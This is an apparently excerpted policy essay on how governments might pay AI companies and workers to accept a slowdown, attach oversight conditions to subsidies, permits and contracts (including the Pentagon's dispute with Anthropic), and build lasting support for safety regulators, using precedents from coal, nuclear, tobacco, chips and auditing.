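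Public AI projects are much more like the canceled programs. A national supercomputer resembles the Super Collider because it depends on public budgets, sits in one place and serves researchers whose colleagues may want the money spent on something else. Unlike a partly built collider, however, a supercomputer with fewer chips than planned still works.

Europe's AI gigafactories could resemble Concorde if several governments sign contracts that none can leave on its own. In 1973 a parliamentary committee criticized Britain and France for committing to Concorde in a single stage, without break points at which either could withdraw. Governments could avoid that mistake by funding each site in stages and agreeing in advance what a partner would owe if it left.

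## Paying owners and workers to accept a slowdown

The Senate voted to compensate companies that had invested in the American supersonic airliner, but only after Congress had ended the program. Governments can also offer money in advance to persuade people who would lose from a policy to accept it. Germany and Spain did this when they decided to give up coal. If AI companies and their workers would accept a slowdown in return for payment, past spending on AI would be a much smaller obstacle to slowing down.

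Compensation for stranded assets is payment to owners for value that a policy change destroys. A government may pay because the law requires it or because it needs the owners' consent, and the amounts and recipients can differ greatly depending on the reason.

### What the law requires

A government that seizes property normally has to pay for it, but one that only restricts how owners use their property often owes nothing. In 1887 the US Supreme Court ruled that Kansas didn't have to compensate Peter Mugler, whose brewery had lost about three-quarters of its value when the state banned alcohol. American courts now also consider how much an owner lost and whether they had good reason to rely on the old rules. Under a training cap, companies would keep their chips and could still use them to run existing models, so their claim to compensation in the United States would probably be weak.

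Owners have a stronger claim to compensation if the government encouraged their investment. Germany extended the lives of its nuclear plants in 2010, then reversed course after the 2011 Fukushima disaster, closing eight reactors and setting a 2022 deadline for the rest. In 2016 the Constitutional Court upheld the phaseout but ruled that the operators deserved more compensation for lost production, according to City AM's *Germany to pay nuclear firms €2.4bn for plant closures*. World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout* reports that the government then agreed to pay up to €1 billion, but the court found this compensation law inadequate too. The government settled in 2021 for €2.4 billion. Greentech Media reported that part of the money covered investments operators had made when Germany renewed their licenses in 2010.

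Vattenfall, which Sweden owns, received €1.425 billion of the settlement. It had also sued Germany under an investment treaty that lets foreign companies take a government to international arbitration. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the companies agreed to drop all these cases. Foreign owners of data centers might bring similar claims over a training cap.

This money did not buy the energy companies' consent to the phaseout, which was nearly complete. Clean Energy Wire's *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros* quotes the ministries as saying the deal had "no consequences for the nuclear phase-out."

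### What governments have paid to win consent

Michael Trebilcock, a professor of law and economics in Toronto, argues that concentrated interests cannot always block reform, noting that governments have privatized companies and expanded environmental rules despite their opposition. He thinks reform becomes feasible when leaders reduce the losses it causes and also appeal to the public's values. In an excerpt from his book *Dealing with Losers* (2014) in Policy Options, he stresses helping specific groups that lose from reform.

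Germany promised RWE €2.6 billion and LEAG up to €1.75 billion to stop burning lignite by 2038. Lignite is a soft brown coal that power companies burn close to the mine. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024), Germany considered closing the plants without payment but rejected this as a stronger interference with property rights. Lexxion's *The European Commission's Opening Decision in the German Lignite Phase-Out Case*, which draws on a legal opinion written for LEAG, treats the money partly as a settlement for giving up legal claims.

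In 2022 RWE agreed to close three large units in 2030 instead of 2038 for no extra money. The original payment may have made RWE more cooperative, but the government also let two older units run 15 months longer while electricity prices were high.

The American tobacco buyout of 2004 instead compensated people for losing a price support. Since the 1930s the government had kept tobacco prices up by limiting production through quotas, which many owners rented to other farmers. Congress abolished the quotas and paid owners $7 and growers $3 for each pound of quota, for a total of about $10 billion over ten years. A levy on cigarette makers and importers covered the cost. The number of tobacco farms fell from about 57,000 in 2002 to 16,000 in 2007, but anyone could still grow tobacco. The buyout therefore resembles paying companies to give up a data center tax exemption more than paying them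 to stop training models.

Spain offers the best evidence on how voters respond. In October 2018 its Socialist government agreed with unions and mining companies to close 28 coal mines by the end of 2019. About 1,677 miners and subcontractors stood to lose their jobs. Those over 48, or with 25 years of service, could retire early. Younger miners were offered €10,000, 35 days' pay for each year of service, and retraining. The affected areas would receive €250 million in support and investment through 2027.

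Bolet, Green and González-Eguino (2023), in *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy*, compared 108 mining municipalities with 416 others in the same three provinces. At the April 2019 election, the Socialist share of the vote rose about 1.8 percentage points more in the mining municipalities. Interviews suggested that unions were responsible for much of the difference, because they supported the agreement and held local meetings to explain it.

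Two details limit what AI policymakers can infer from this. The election was eight months before the mines' deadline, so voters were responding mostly to a promise. And EU rules already required uncompetitive mines that received subsidies to close by the end of 2018, so miners were choosing between closure with help and probable closure without it. AI companies, by contrast, are growing and can keep growing without a deal. Spain did continue to move away from coal, which fell from 14.3 percent of its electricity in 2018 to 2.8 percent in 2022, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *From phasing-out to phasing-in*.

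### The argument for buying out AI companies

Applied to AI, the argument for compensation has four premises.

1. A slowdown would prevent more harm than it would cause.
2. The people who would lose from it are able to block it.
3. They would accept a payment smaller than the net benefit of the slowdown.
4. The government can work out whom to pay and how much, and can hold them to the agreement.

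Conclusion: the government should offer to pay.

Anyone who rejects the first premise has no reason to want a slowdown, with or without compensation. The second premise may be false if enough voters want a slowdown. Germany, for example, closed its reactors ten years before it settled with their owners. Most objections to compensation concern the last two premises.

### Overbuilding and inflated claims

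If companies expect compensation, they may build too much. Suppose a $10 billion data center would earn $13 billion without a cap and nothing with one, and the chance of a cap is 30 percent. The expected loss is $0.9 billion (0.7 × 13 − 10), so the company shouldn't build. If the government promises to refund the cost, the company instead has an expected gain of $2.1 billion (0.7 × 13 + 0.3 × 10 − 10), and taxpayers carry the risk. *Transition Policy*, by the legal economist Louis Kaplow, compares compensation with alternatives such as exempting old investments or delaying a reform, emphasizing their effects on private incentives.

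A cut-off date can prevent this. The government would pay only for equipment that companies owned before it announced the scheme, much as the 2004 tobacco buyout based payments on 2002 quotas. For AI, an early date would also reduce the bill, because chips lose their value quickly. However, companies might doubt that the cut-off would hold and keep building in the hope that a later government would pay them anyway.

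Estimates of lost profits are another problem. Germany's first calculation for its lignite companies assumed that the plants would otherwise have run for another 48 to 70 years. The European Commission doubted this, so Germany submitted a new calculation for RWE that counted profits only through 2026. Germany used both calculations to justify the same €2.6 billion payment to RWE, which the negotiators had already agreed on.

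Paying only the depreciated cost of the equipment leaves less room for argument. Fourteen of RWE's 16 installations would have been fully written off by their closing dates, and the other two would have had a book value of about €570 million, so RWE would have received about a fifth of what it got. For AI, the amount would also depend on which accounts the government used. Because of the first-year deduction for servers, nearly new ones may have a value of zero in American companies' tax records. A government that used those records would owe almost nothing, but companies would be unlikely to accept that.

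Auctions are a third way to limit overpayment. Germany asked owners of hard coal plants to bid the payment they would accept to close, and announced that plants still open after 2026 would face closure without compensation. This gave owners a reason to bid early and not ask for too much. Germany didn't auction lignite closures, partly because two companies owned 90 percent of the lignite capacity. AI computing has a similar problem, since Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of it at the end of 2025.

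### Whether owners deserve the money

Many people would object to paying some of the world's richest companies for a risk they chose to take. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* urges the US government to rule out a bailout. It lists the support the government already gives the industry, including a $1 billion loan to restart a nuclear plant that will power Microsoft's data centers. Compensation could make taxpayers pay again for equipment they had already helped a company buy.

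Britain's abolition of slavery is the extreme case. Under an act of 1833, the government paid slaveholders £20 million, about 40 percent of its annual spending. British taxpayers finished repaying the money borrowed for this in 2015. The enslaved people received nothing, and most had to keep working for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices" until 1838. The payment helped get abolition through a Parliament in which slaveholders had considerable influence. But it treated human beings as legitimate property and compensated the wrongdoers instead of their victims.

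Owning computer chips is not comparable to owning people, but the case shows that a payment can be politically effective and still unjust, and that the people with the strongest moral claim may have too little power to be part of the bargain. An AI company that knowingly created a serious danger would have a weak moral claim to compensation, even if its consent would be useful.

One reply is to pay workers and local governments before shareholders. Bolet and colleagues cite research suggesting that people regard investment in a community as more appropriate, and less like a bribe, than cash. Germany promised its coal regions up to €40 billion by 2038, about nine times what it promised the lignite companies. Similar payments for an AI slowdown would be relatively cheap. Spain's package came to about €150,000 for each lost job, including local investment. At that rate, compensation would cost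 about $4 billion even if all of the roughly 25,000 permanent workers at American data centers lost their jobs. Replacing all the revenue Loudoun County gets from data centers for five years would cost another $6.5 billion.

These payments could deprive AI companies of local allies, but they wouldn't win over the companies themselves.

### Expected profits

OpenAI's investors valued it at $852 billion in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Most of that value depends on profits they hope it will make. If a training cap reduced the valuation by 30 percent, shareholders would lose about $256 billion, but nobody can know in advance whether the drop would be 5, 30 or 80 percent. The market price is also an unreliable guide, because it already reflects investors' guesses about future regulation.

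Paying companies only for the equipment they have bought, and not for the profits they expected, would be affordable but may not satisfy the companies with the most to lose from a cap. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, as Epoch AI notes, so the payments would go mainly to cloud companies, which could rent the same chips to someone else. The two developers might receive little and still owe rent under long contracts.

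### A rough estimate for a training cap

Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) puts total AI investment since 2022 at $1.8 trillion by the end of 2026, including about $1 trillion in 2026. This total probably includes some chip factories, so it may overstate what companies have invested in AI computing. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) gives $1.1 trillion for five large cloud companies over five years, but leaves out other owners and includes spending unrelated to AI. Chip sales would give too low a figure because chip prices exclude much of the cost of servers and buildings, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains.

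The next step is to subtract depreciation. Suppose the investment from 2026 is half a year old on average and the rest is two years old. If equipment is again 68 percent of the cost and lasts five years, and everything else lasts 30, about $1.5 trillion of the original $1.8 trillion remains. Analysts disagree about how long the equipment stays useful. Research Affiliates' *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* considers useful lives of two to seven years, which would leave between $1.1 trillion and $1.6 trillion.

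Most of this capital could continue to run existing models or do other work. If a cap displaced a quarter of it, the most that frontier R&D was using at the end of 2025, and half of that quarter found no other use, the stranded value would be

$1.5 trillion × 0.25 × 0.5 ≈ $190 billion.

The table changes one assumption at a time, then combines them.

| Assumption | Stranded value |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | $190 billion |
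| Equipment lasts two years | $140 billion |
| Equipment lasts seven years | $200 billion |
| Frontier R&D uses 40% of the capital | $300 billion |
| Only a fifth of the displaced capital finds no other use | $75 billion |
| None of the displaced capital finds another use | $375 billion |
| Lowest combination | $55 billion |
| Highest combination | $640 billion |

The demand for displaced chips matters most. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that computing was scarce and that hourly GPU rental prices had risen by about 30 percent that year. The world's supply of AI computing tripled in 2025. If demand for uses other than frontier R&D grew that quickly, it could absorb the displaced quarter of chips in about three months, provided companies bought fewer new chips in the meantime. The loss would then fall largely on chip makers, which a scheme for stranded equipment wouldn't compensate.

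The estimate also assumes that governments can tell training from inference. Barnett suggests that if rival countries didn't trust the monitoring, they might, as a last resort, switch off their AI chips and let inspectors confirm that they were off. Almost all of the $1.5 trillion could then be stranded.

The starting estimate of $190 billion is roughly 25 times Germany's nuclear and lignite payments, which total about €6.8 billion, or nearly $8 billion. But several countries would share the AI bill. Goldman Sachs expects about 58 percent of AI investment in 2026 to take place in the United States. That share of the bill would be $110 billion, or about 0.4 percent of a year's American output. Germany's payments are about 0.2 percent of its annual output, so cost alone doesn't rule out compensation for equipment.

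However, compensation will cost more the longer it is delayed. S&P Global reports that analysts expect the five cloud companies to spend another $5.3 trillion by 2030, nearly five times what they spent over the past five years.

### Proposals so far

No government appears to have offered to compensate AI companies for a slowdown, and there seems to be no detailed public plan for doing so. People worried about AI have discussed online whether donors could pay researchers to stop, but a developer or researcher who accepted would leave the work to rivals unless a law restrained those rivals too. *A frontier AI company should shut down* calls for a company to close voluntarily. One reader replied that shareholders would be unlikely to agree, and the discussion also included a suggestion that companies secure the option to shut down before going public.

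Recent proposals would mostly move money from owners to the public. Sanders introduced a bill to give the public half ownership of AI companies. Ma (2026) reported in Fortune that David Sacks opposed the bill but admitted it appealed even to some conservatives. If the government already owned half of a company, it would need to compensate only the other shareholders for a slowdown, but it would bear half of the loss itself.

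Altman has suggested that each leading American developer put 5 percent of its shares into a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. OpenAI's contribution would have been worth about $43 billion at its March valuation, or roughly $125 per American. The first dividends would be small, but they would be visible and easy to trace to AI. If they grew, they could give voters a reason to oppose a slowdown.

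Tradable permits could compensate companies without a public payment. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* discusses Plan A, a proposal for regulating AI chips. Plan A suggests that if production of consumer chips approached twice its current level, governments might need a cap-and-trade system, which would limit the total and let companies trade permits within it. A similar system could cover training runs. If existing developers received the permits for free, those who gave up training could sell theirs. But the permits would be valuable, so a later government that wanted a stricter cap might have to buy out the holders, as Congress did with the tobacco quotas.

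## Attaching oversight conditions to subsidies, permits and contracts

Germany paid coal companies to accept limits on plants they had already built. A government can also set conditions earlier, when it first gives a company public money, a permit or a contract. This practice, called conditionality, makes the support depend on duties that the company accepts. If conditions work, a government could use its spending on AI to secure oversight, even if the same spending creates opponents of a slowdown.

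### How a condition works

The government offers a benefit, the company accepts a duty, someone checks whether it complies, and the company loses something if it doesn't.

| Benefit | Typical duty | Who checks | What the company can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factory grant | Finish each stage by an agreed date | US Commerce Department | Later payments, or money it has already received |
| Sales tax exemption | Invest a minimum amount and create jobs | State tax or development agency | The exemption, and sometimes its past savings |
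| Connection to the power grid | Pay for the power it reserves | Utility and state regulator | Fees, deposits or its power supply |
| Government contract | Supply a system on the buyer's terms | The agency that buys it | The contract, and possibly future ones |

A company will accept a duty that costs less than the benefit is worth, but it may stop complying once it has the benefit. Suppose a government gives an AI developer $100 million to let outside evaluators test its models for ten years, and the testing costs the developer $6 million a year. If the government pays everything at the start and can't get it back, the developer saves $54 million by ending the tests after one year. If the government instead pays $10 million for each year of testing, the developer loses a net $4 million a year by ending the tests.

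### Leverage before and after construction

The economist Raymond Vernon described what he called the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a study of multinational companies. Before a mining company invests, it can choose among several countries, so a government has to offer generous terms. Once the mine is working, the company can't move it, so bargaining power shifts to the government, which can raise taxes or demand a larger share.

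Data centers have faced similar changes. Prince William County raised its tax on computer equipment after the industry had arrived, and Virginia added a tax on data centers' electricity. Companies that expect such changes may demand higher returns, make shorter commitments or insist on agreements like the ones Virginia was reluctant to break.

A government has the most leverage over a subsidy recipient before it pays. ExecutiveGov reports that the Commerce Department has paid out about 42 percent of its $31.5 billion in CHIPS Act grants. Intel has received its full grant, so Commerce can no longer influence it by withholding payments, but most of the grant money for other companies is still unpaid.

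The obsolescing bargain qualifies the argument that AI spending makes slowdowns harder. Money already spent may make a government reluctant to stop a project, but it also makes it harder for the owner to escape regulation. Data center owners can escape more easily than mine owners, because servers make up most of a data center's cost, and each time owners replace them, about every five years, they can put the new ones somewhere else. A developer can also move a training run to another data center without moving any equipment.

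### What happened to the CHIPS Act duties

The CHIPS Act grants came with an unusually long list of conditions. After January 2025 the Trump administration renegotiated many of them, most visibly in the deal that gave the government a stake in Intel.

| Duty | Original terms | What changed for Intel |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in China | For ten years, recipients can't build advanced chip plants there or expand one by more than 5 percent, or they must repay the award | Limits on expanding in certain countries remain |
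| Repayment for delay | Commerce can recover money if a company misses target dates, and can also waive repayment | No further milestones |
| Profit sharing | Companies share profits above an agreed threshold | Dropped |
| Childcare | Applicants for more than $150 million had to plan childcare for factory and construction workers | Commerce lifted some workforce duties, possibly including this one |

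ChannelNews' *CHIPS Act Requirements for Intel Waived* reports that Intel only had to show it had spent $7.9 billion on eligible projects and no longer has to share its cash flow with the government. GAO found profit-sharing agreements in 27 of the first 40 projects.

Commerce has amended awards to 14 companies in all. According to Manufacturing Dive, the amendments cover workforce activities, milestones, and equity or profit sharing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that "all the deals are getting better," meaning better for taxpayers (quoted in Axios, *Lutnick confirms CHIPS Act deals are up for renegotiation*, 2025). When deciding the size of an award, Commerce now also considers whether the company will give the government equity. The administration therefore kept using conditions but changed what it asked for.

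Staged payment seems to be the best enforced of the original terms. By April 2026, companies had completed every milestone that was due but were behind schedule on others. But Commerce had revised some of the milestones, so this is weaker evidence of compliance than it appears. The threat of repayment remains untested. As of June 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no factory award that Commerce had publicly rescinded or reduced.

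The China limits may have lasted because Congress wrote them into the act, whereas Biden's Commerce Department added the childcare and profit-sharing terms when it invited applications. But both parties also want to restrict China's chip industry, and neither childcare nor profit sharing had that kind of support.

### State and local terms for data centers

Most states that exempt data centers from sales tax require investment and jobs in return. Texas typically asks for 20 jobs and, according to Robinson's *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*, at least $200 million of investment over five years. Virginia normally requires 50 jobs, about as many as a typical building needs anyway, so a company can meet the condition without changing its plans.

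Terms for electricity are more demanding. In 2025, Ohio's regulators let the utility AEP charge large new data centers for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Connection requests then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, probably because many developers had reserved power for projects they might never build. A Texas law passed that year requires large new sites to let the grid operator cut their power in an emergency.

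Washington State may go further. On November 30, 2026, Governor Bob Ferguson promised "the most comprehensive data center regulations in the country" (Washington Governor's Office, *Governor Ferguson announces plan to end data center tax breaks*, 2026). Under his plan, data centers would have to pay for their power without raising other customers' bills, meet strict water standards, contribute to the state's clean energy goals and disclose how much water and energy they use. Public agencies could no longer sign nondisclosure agreements about data center projects.

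Ferguson would also end the state's last tax exemption for new data centers, which would raise just over $25 million a year. He is offering the industry less money while asking more of it, so his leverage comes from data centers' need for electricity, water and land.

The legislature still has to approve the plan. A similar bill failed in the state Senate earlier in 2026 after what Sundberg calls intense lobbying by companies including Amazon and Microsoft. Drew MacEwen, a Republican state senator, argues that Ferguson's plan is a sign to businesses that they aren't welcome. A coalition of more than 100 organizations considers the plan too weak and wants a moratorium.

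### Whether any condition covers AI models

None of these terms concerns the safety of the AI models that data centers train or run. No subsidy or building permit anywhere seems to depend on it, although Sanders's draft moratorium would tie construction to AI safety laws. The conditions on American chip exports to the Gulf come closer. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain buy advanced chips if they met security and reporting requirements. Those requirements concern who controls the chips, and a developer could meet them all while training a dangerous model.

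Local officials would struggle to enforce a condition on models. A county inspector can measure noise and water use but can't tell whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The owner of a data center often rents it to someone else and may not know what the tenant is training. A developer could also train the model in another state and then run it in the county that imposed the condition.

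Some states regulate developers directly instead. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents whether or not they receive public support. A permit could reinforce such a law by requiring data centers to rent only to developers that comply with it. The county would then check whether a tenant complies with the law instead of testing its models.

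### Federal rules for buying AI

Government contracts already include some conditions on models. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test AI before using it for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety, and to keep monitoring it afterward. It also told them to bar suppliers from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without permission. In December it added that language models should be truthful and ideologically neutral.

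These rules protect the government and the people its decisions affect. They don't limit what a supplier may develop for other customers, and the April rules exempt national security systems, where some of the most dangerous uses of AI could occur.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use." This condition prevents suppliers from adding their own restrictions, and it led to a dispute with Anthropic.

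### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Under the terms described in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic allowed uses such as analyzing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

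When the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of Claude, the company gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing surveillance law didn't anticipate what AI makes possible. It also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Hegseth called the concerns understandable but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the Pentagon.

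On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions if it refused. Anthropic refused, and President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a risk under two separate laws, which sent the dispute to two courts.

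In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics." She noted that the Pentagon had continued to negotiate with Anthropic after calling it a threat. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

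In September, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump's agenda, makes a related case for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that the military can't plan with confidence if an important supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

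The appeals judges disagreed about whether a supplier has to mean harm to be a risk. The law refers to people who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority considered only Anthropic's actions, not its motives. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress meant deliberate subversion by deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk merely by being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade group, supported Anthropic in the case.

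On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless it does, Anthropic remains excluded from military contracts.

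The contract itself gave the Pentagon little power over Anthropic. It was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 1.5 percent of what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on computing in 2025. Hegseth's power came mainly from his ability to influence Anthropic's other customers. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. It didn't give in, but a smaller supplier might have had to.

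The dispute should also worry anyone who hopes to use procurement to make AI safer. This administration used its threats to remove a supplier's limits, though a future one could make the same threats to demand more safety testing. If the appeals court's reading stands, other suppliers may hesitate to set limits of their own.

### What subsidies and permits can buy

State incentives are a small part of the cost of the largest AI data centers, so they give states little leverage to impose oversight conditions. A company would rather lose a $50 million tax break than accept a duty that costs $60 million. Grants for chip factories have a similar weakness, because the government can ask for less in return when it pays a smaller share. Lutnick called paying even 10 percent of a project's cost "overly generous," as reported in Raffetto (2025), *CHIPS Act Contracts Under Renegotiation by Commerce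 Department*. Subsidies give more leverage over colocation centers, where they are a much larger share of investment.

A state can attach costlier conditions to permits and power than to a tax break, provided that the company has no equally good alternative. Suppose a campus would earn a profit of $300 million at its preferred site and $200 million in another state, where it would open a year later. The company would accept conditions costing up to $100 million to stay, twice the value of the tax break. If the other state imposed the same conditions, moving wouldn't help, and the company would accept conditions costing up to $300 million before giving up the project. A national rule, or an agreement among the states with the most spare power, would therefore be much stronger than a condition in one state.

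Conditions can also delay projects. The Commerce Department didn't sign its first final CHIPS factory award until September 2024, two years after the act passed, and critics such as the journalist Ezra Klein blamed the number of conditions. They probably don't explain the whole delay, because Commerce also had to examine each company's finances and negotiate the size of its award. But every condition takes time to negotiate and gives opponents something to attack. A government that wants safety testing would do better to ask for that alone than to add it to a long list.

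### Whether conditions last

Delay also exposes an agreement to a change of government. According to a letter from Lutnick (2025), the canceled agreement with Natcast, the chip research center, was made only in the last week of the Biden administration. The Intel deal shows that a new government can also drop duties while continuing to pay. A duty that Congress writes into law is safer than one that officials negotiate, though a waiver can weaken either.

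A government may also go easy on companies whose success it depends on. The US government now owns part of Intel, for example, so punishing the company for breaking a remaining condition could reduce the value of the government's own shares. Profit sharing and a county's reliance on data center taxes create milder versions of this conflict. Prince William County's tax increase shows that such governments can still be tough, but a government that needs revenue finds it easier to raise a tax than to enforce a rule that might reduce its revenue.

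A legislature can limit the conflict by giving enforcement to a body that neither awards the money nor collects the revenue. Many states already do this with electricity, where a utility commission approves the terms on which data centers get power.

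## Whether safety institutions can win defenders of their own

A separate enforcement body will still need allies when companies or a new government want to weaken it. Allies are hard to find because safety benefits everyone a little, mostly without their noticing, and nobody can identify the people a model test saved. The costs fall on a few developers that know how much they are paying and employ people to argue for lower costs.

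The political scientist Eric Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that policies are likely to run into trouble when their beneficiaries are scattered and they impose large losses on particular groups. Public health rules that slightly reduce the spread of a disease, one of his examples, struggle to attract a broad coalition even if they do a lot of good. AI oversight resembles those rules.

### Why some reforms last

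In *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, Patashnik and Zelizer argue that reforms with scattered benefits can still last, usually because they change institutions in favor of common interests or pay service providers who then want to protect their "spoils."

Airline deregulation is Patashnik's example of a lasting reform. In 1978 Congress set a date for abolishing the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had protected airlines from competition. New airlines appeared, and existing ones invested in new routes. Anyone who wanted to restore the old system would have had to rebuild the agency and waste those investments. By contrast, the Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many loopholes but left Congress's procedures for writing tax bills unchanged, and lobbyists soon won new loopholes. Federal procurement reform in the 1990s had mixed results. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, describes Patashnik's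 view that the procurement reform gained support from government staff and new technology suppliers, but that the old interest groups remained and Congress still concentrated on scandals.

Companies' investments can help protect safety rules, just as they can help protect subsidies, because a company that has already spent money to comply gains less from repeal. Suppose complying with a testing rule costs a developer $40 million up front and $10 million a year. Blocking the rule before the developer complies would save it $90 million over five years. Repealing the rule after the developer has built its testing facility would save it only $50 million over the next five. The developer may still dislike the rule, but it has less reason to fight it. A rule that only requires companies to publish a safety plan gets little of this protection, because complying costs little up front.

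These investments take time to build. Patashnik cites research by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, who found that a US spending program has a 4 to 5 percent chance of changing or ending in each of its first ten years. At that rate, between a third and two-fifths of programs change or end within a decade. Regulations may follow a different pattern, but all AI safety laws are still in their vulnerable early years.

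### How the US drug regulator gained power

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what drugs companies can sell, became powerful without patients organizing first. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter attributes much of its power to its reputation. According to Asterisk's summary of his argument, the public admired the agency, Congress respected it, drug companies feared it and scientists broadly accepted it. Some of these groups also acted as constituencies.

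In the Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), Carpenter said the most vivid event in building the FDA's reputation was Frances Kelsey's refusal to allow thalidomide onto the American market. In Europe and Australia, where companies sold the drug, thousands of children were born with severe birth defects. Successful prevention is usually invisible, but Americans could see in other countries what Kelsey had prevented at home. An AI regulator might gain a similar reputation if it blocked a model that then caused serious harm elsewhere. The regulator can't plan for such an event, though, and a dangerous model released abroad could harm people everywhere.

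The FDA also has a power that most AI testing bodies lack. Companies can't sell a new drug without its approval, so they have to keep its trust even if they dislike it. Carpenter told Pharmaceutical Executive that the theory that industry controlled the agency fails to explain most of its history, because the drug industry and the American Medical Association strongly opposed many of its growing powers. *Drug Kingpin*, a review of his book in Issues in Science and Technology, praises the history but finds it less useful for understanding what motivates regulators. The book also describes an unusually successful agency, and others may have cultivated their reputations just as carefully and failed.

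### Auditors after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It required auditors to check and report on large companies' internal financial controls, a duty known as attestation. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. Auditors have defended the attestation requirement, which gives them more work, much more actively than they have defended the board that supervises them.

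In 2025 House Republicans tried to abolish the PCAOB and move its duties to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in the same budget bill that ended many clean energy credits. Six former board members warned of great harm to investors and doubted that the SEC could match the board's expertise (Ho, 2025, *Former Board Members Speak out Against Legislative Effort to Eliminate PCAOB*). A committee of European audit regulators called the PCAOB "a well-established regulator," according to Thomson Reuters. The CFA Institute, which represents investment professionals, asked Senate leaders to remove the plan. But the AICPA, the main accountants' institute, took no side. Its statement praised "healthy oversight" and offered to help policymakers with possible changes (AICPA, 2025).

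A Senate procedure saved the board. On June 19, the Senate parliamentarian ruled that the plan to eliminate it didn't belong in a budget bill and would therefore need 60 votes (Flook 2025, *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into ‘Byrd Rule’ Wall in Senate*). The CFA Institute had made the same argument in its letter. The board's defenders may have helped by drawing attention to the rule, but their influence didn't clearly decide any vote.

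Auditors have been more outspoken about attestation, which brings them fees. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to require attestation only from the largest companies, and to raise the threshold for that group from $700 million of publicly traded shares to $2 billion (Ho, *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs*). About 60 percent of the companies that now need attestation would become exempt, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework* (2026). Newly public companies would be exempt for five years, regardless of size.

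The Center for Audit Quality, which speaks for auditors, opposed the five-year exemption in its *Comment Letter to the SEC on Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) and suggested narrower changes. NASAA (2026), the association of state securities regulators, also objected, writing that the proposal would reduce the amount and quality of information available to investors. The SEC hadn't settled the matter by November. Its *Comments on Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations* (2026) shows that officials were still meeting interested groups that month. Auditors had failed to prevent earlier exemptions for smaller companies.

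The PCAOB has survived in a weaker form. The Justice Department was still defending it against a constitutional challenge in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump DOJ Defends Audit Board That Survived GOP Elimination Bid* (2025). But the SEC has replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget and staff. PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 20 percent of the audits they examined at the four largest firms in 2024, and in only 8 percent in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that continuing the earlier trend would have given 14 to 17 percent, and puts the odds that chance alone explains the drop at 1 in 14,000. The post suggests that the board or the SEC may have become lax, but says this is speculation because the process is confidential. Audits may also have improved.

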